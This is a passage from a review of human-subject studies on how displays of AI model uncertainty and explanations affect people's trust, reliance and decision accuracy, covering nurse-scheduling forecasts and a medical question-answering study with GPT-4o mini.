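Researchers have also tested showing people a model's predictive uncertainty, with and without explanations. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, the model was right in 75% of the selected cases. People who saw only its predictions were no more accurate than the model, but people who also saw its confidence were. Adding error rates and explanations did not improve accuracy further. When both the participant and the model were confident, the group with explanations became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's advice, which may be a sign of over-reliance.

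A display of error rates can also easily describe the wrong quantity. Participants read on the screen that the model was correct 59% of the time when it predicted a high salary, but the paper describes this figure as recall, the share of people with high salaries whom the model identifies. A model could identify only 59% of these people and still be right 90% of the time when it predicts a high salary. If the figure was recall, the display may have given participants too much reason to distrust those predictions.

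In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed forecasts of staff absences and patients' care needs to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts. One version had only a line, and another added a shaded 95% prediction interval. Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the interval appeared, while trust scores did not differ significantly.

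Many participants misread the display, so their lower confidence was not necessarily a sensible response to an uncertain forecast. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. Scores on these questions averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1, compared with at least 0.94 for identifying days that needed a schedule change. A note explaining the band did not solve the problem. Some participants who understood the band still didn't know how to use it, although one planner suggested scheduling extra staff when absences were hard to predict.

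A third version also showed how accurate past forecasts had been. Confidence averaged 4.44, which was not significantly different from the average for either of the other versions. Participants always saw this version last, so practice may have affected the result.

The same staff then reviewed six suggested shift changes, once with a short reason for each and once without. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same. Eye tracking showed that the share of viewing time spent on the schedule fell from 73% to 65% when the reasons appeared. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants treated the reasons as a substitute for checking the schedule. The time needed to read the extra text could also explain the drop, even if participants checked the schedule just as carefully. The study did not measure whether accepting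 a suggestion was the right decision.

For language models, the uncertainty can apply to a whole answer, a step in its reasoning or a single word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these levels in a study of 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared responses from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half the responses were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

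One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about its whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty for each. A third saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) |
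|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

The shaded words increased overall agreement significantly, from 67% to 73%. But agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so accuracy did not improve. A word's probability is also ambiguous, because a model may split probability between two synonyms even when the fact itself is not in doubt.

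The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged, but participants who saw it clicked on links and searched the web less often than those who saw no uncertainty. The paper gives inconsistent click rates for this group, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Participants seem to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence, even though the same model had produced both the answer and the uncertainties. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their own answers.

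None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the trust people reported at the end. Better estimates of uncertainty might still help, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select responses for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they note that language models are often overconfident when wrong. The three displays also differed in visual design, and partly in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

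### Bands, numbers, words and suppression

Few of these experiments compared different ways of showing the same uncertainty. Forecast bands confused the hospital staff, but plus-or-minus numbers might not have helped them either. Wang and colleagues adopted such numbers after many people in a pilot failed comprehension tests on violin plots, which show the whole distribution. The numbers were easier to learn but did not improve decisions.

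Words can be easier to read than bands, but small differences in wording matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than a more impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing bands with coloured risk categories or written warnings. This is reasonable for planners who need to know when to schedule extra staff, though the experiment did not test it. Rollwagen and colleagues also cite a study of skin cancer screening in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency, such as 7 cases in 10, helped people adjust their reliance.

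Suppressing uncertain features produced the clearest improvement in the wine experiment, but it is also the format most likely to mislead. One participant thought it would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements, which it cannot do. An applicant or auditor needs to know when a model relies heavily on an unreliable reading, and suppression makes this harder to see. Participants could switch back to the original explanation, which is a sensible safeguard.

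The quality scores for explanations of images helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score or interval that doesn't do this may change people's confidence or reliance without improving their decisions. To detect the difference, an experiment needs cases where the model is wrong and a comparison group that doesn't see the score or interval.

### Scope, access and uncertainty in one experiment

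None of the studies described here varied scope, model access and uncertainty independently:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Trust | Reliance | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | Local or global explanation; biased or corrected data | No (perceived fairness only) | No | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Display of local explanations; fairness of the model | Yes | No | No |
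| Papantonis and Belle | Confidence, error rates, then both scopes of explanation together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Showing or suppressing uncertainty in the explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only with a correct system |
| Röber and colleagues | Type of local explanation | No (inferred from reliance) | Yes | Yes |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Prediction intervals; reasons for advice | Yes | Yes, for advice | No |
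| Villavicencio and colleagues | Level of detail of the uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dodge and colleagues came closest to varying access to the model, though not deliberately. Their influence explanation used the model's coefficients, while their sensitivity explanation needed only its predictions. The two explanations also differed in scope, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of scope.

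An experiment that varied whether explanations are local or global, whether they are model-agnostic or model-specific, and whether people are told their uncertainty would need at least eight groups, or 384 people at the 48 per group that Villavicencio and colleagues used. But if KernelSHAP, which is model-agnostic, and TreeSHAP, which is model-specific, give the same values for a loan applicant, the applicant can't tell which one the bank used. The choice between them can affect people's decisions only by changing what they see, such as the size of the error or how long they wait for an answer. A more useful experiment would therefore give people local and global explanations with known amounts of error, tell only some of them how large the error is, and test whether those people rely less on the explanations that are wrong.
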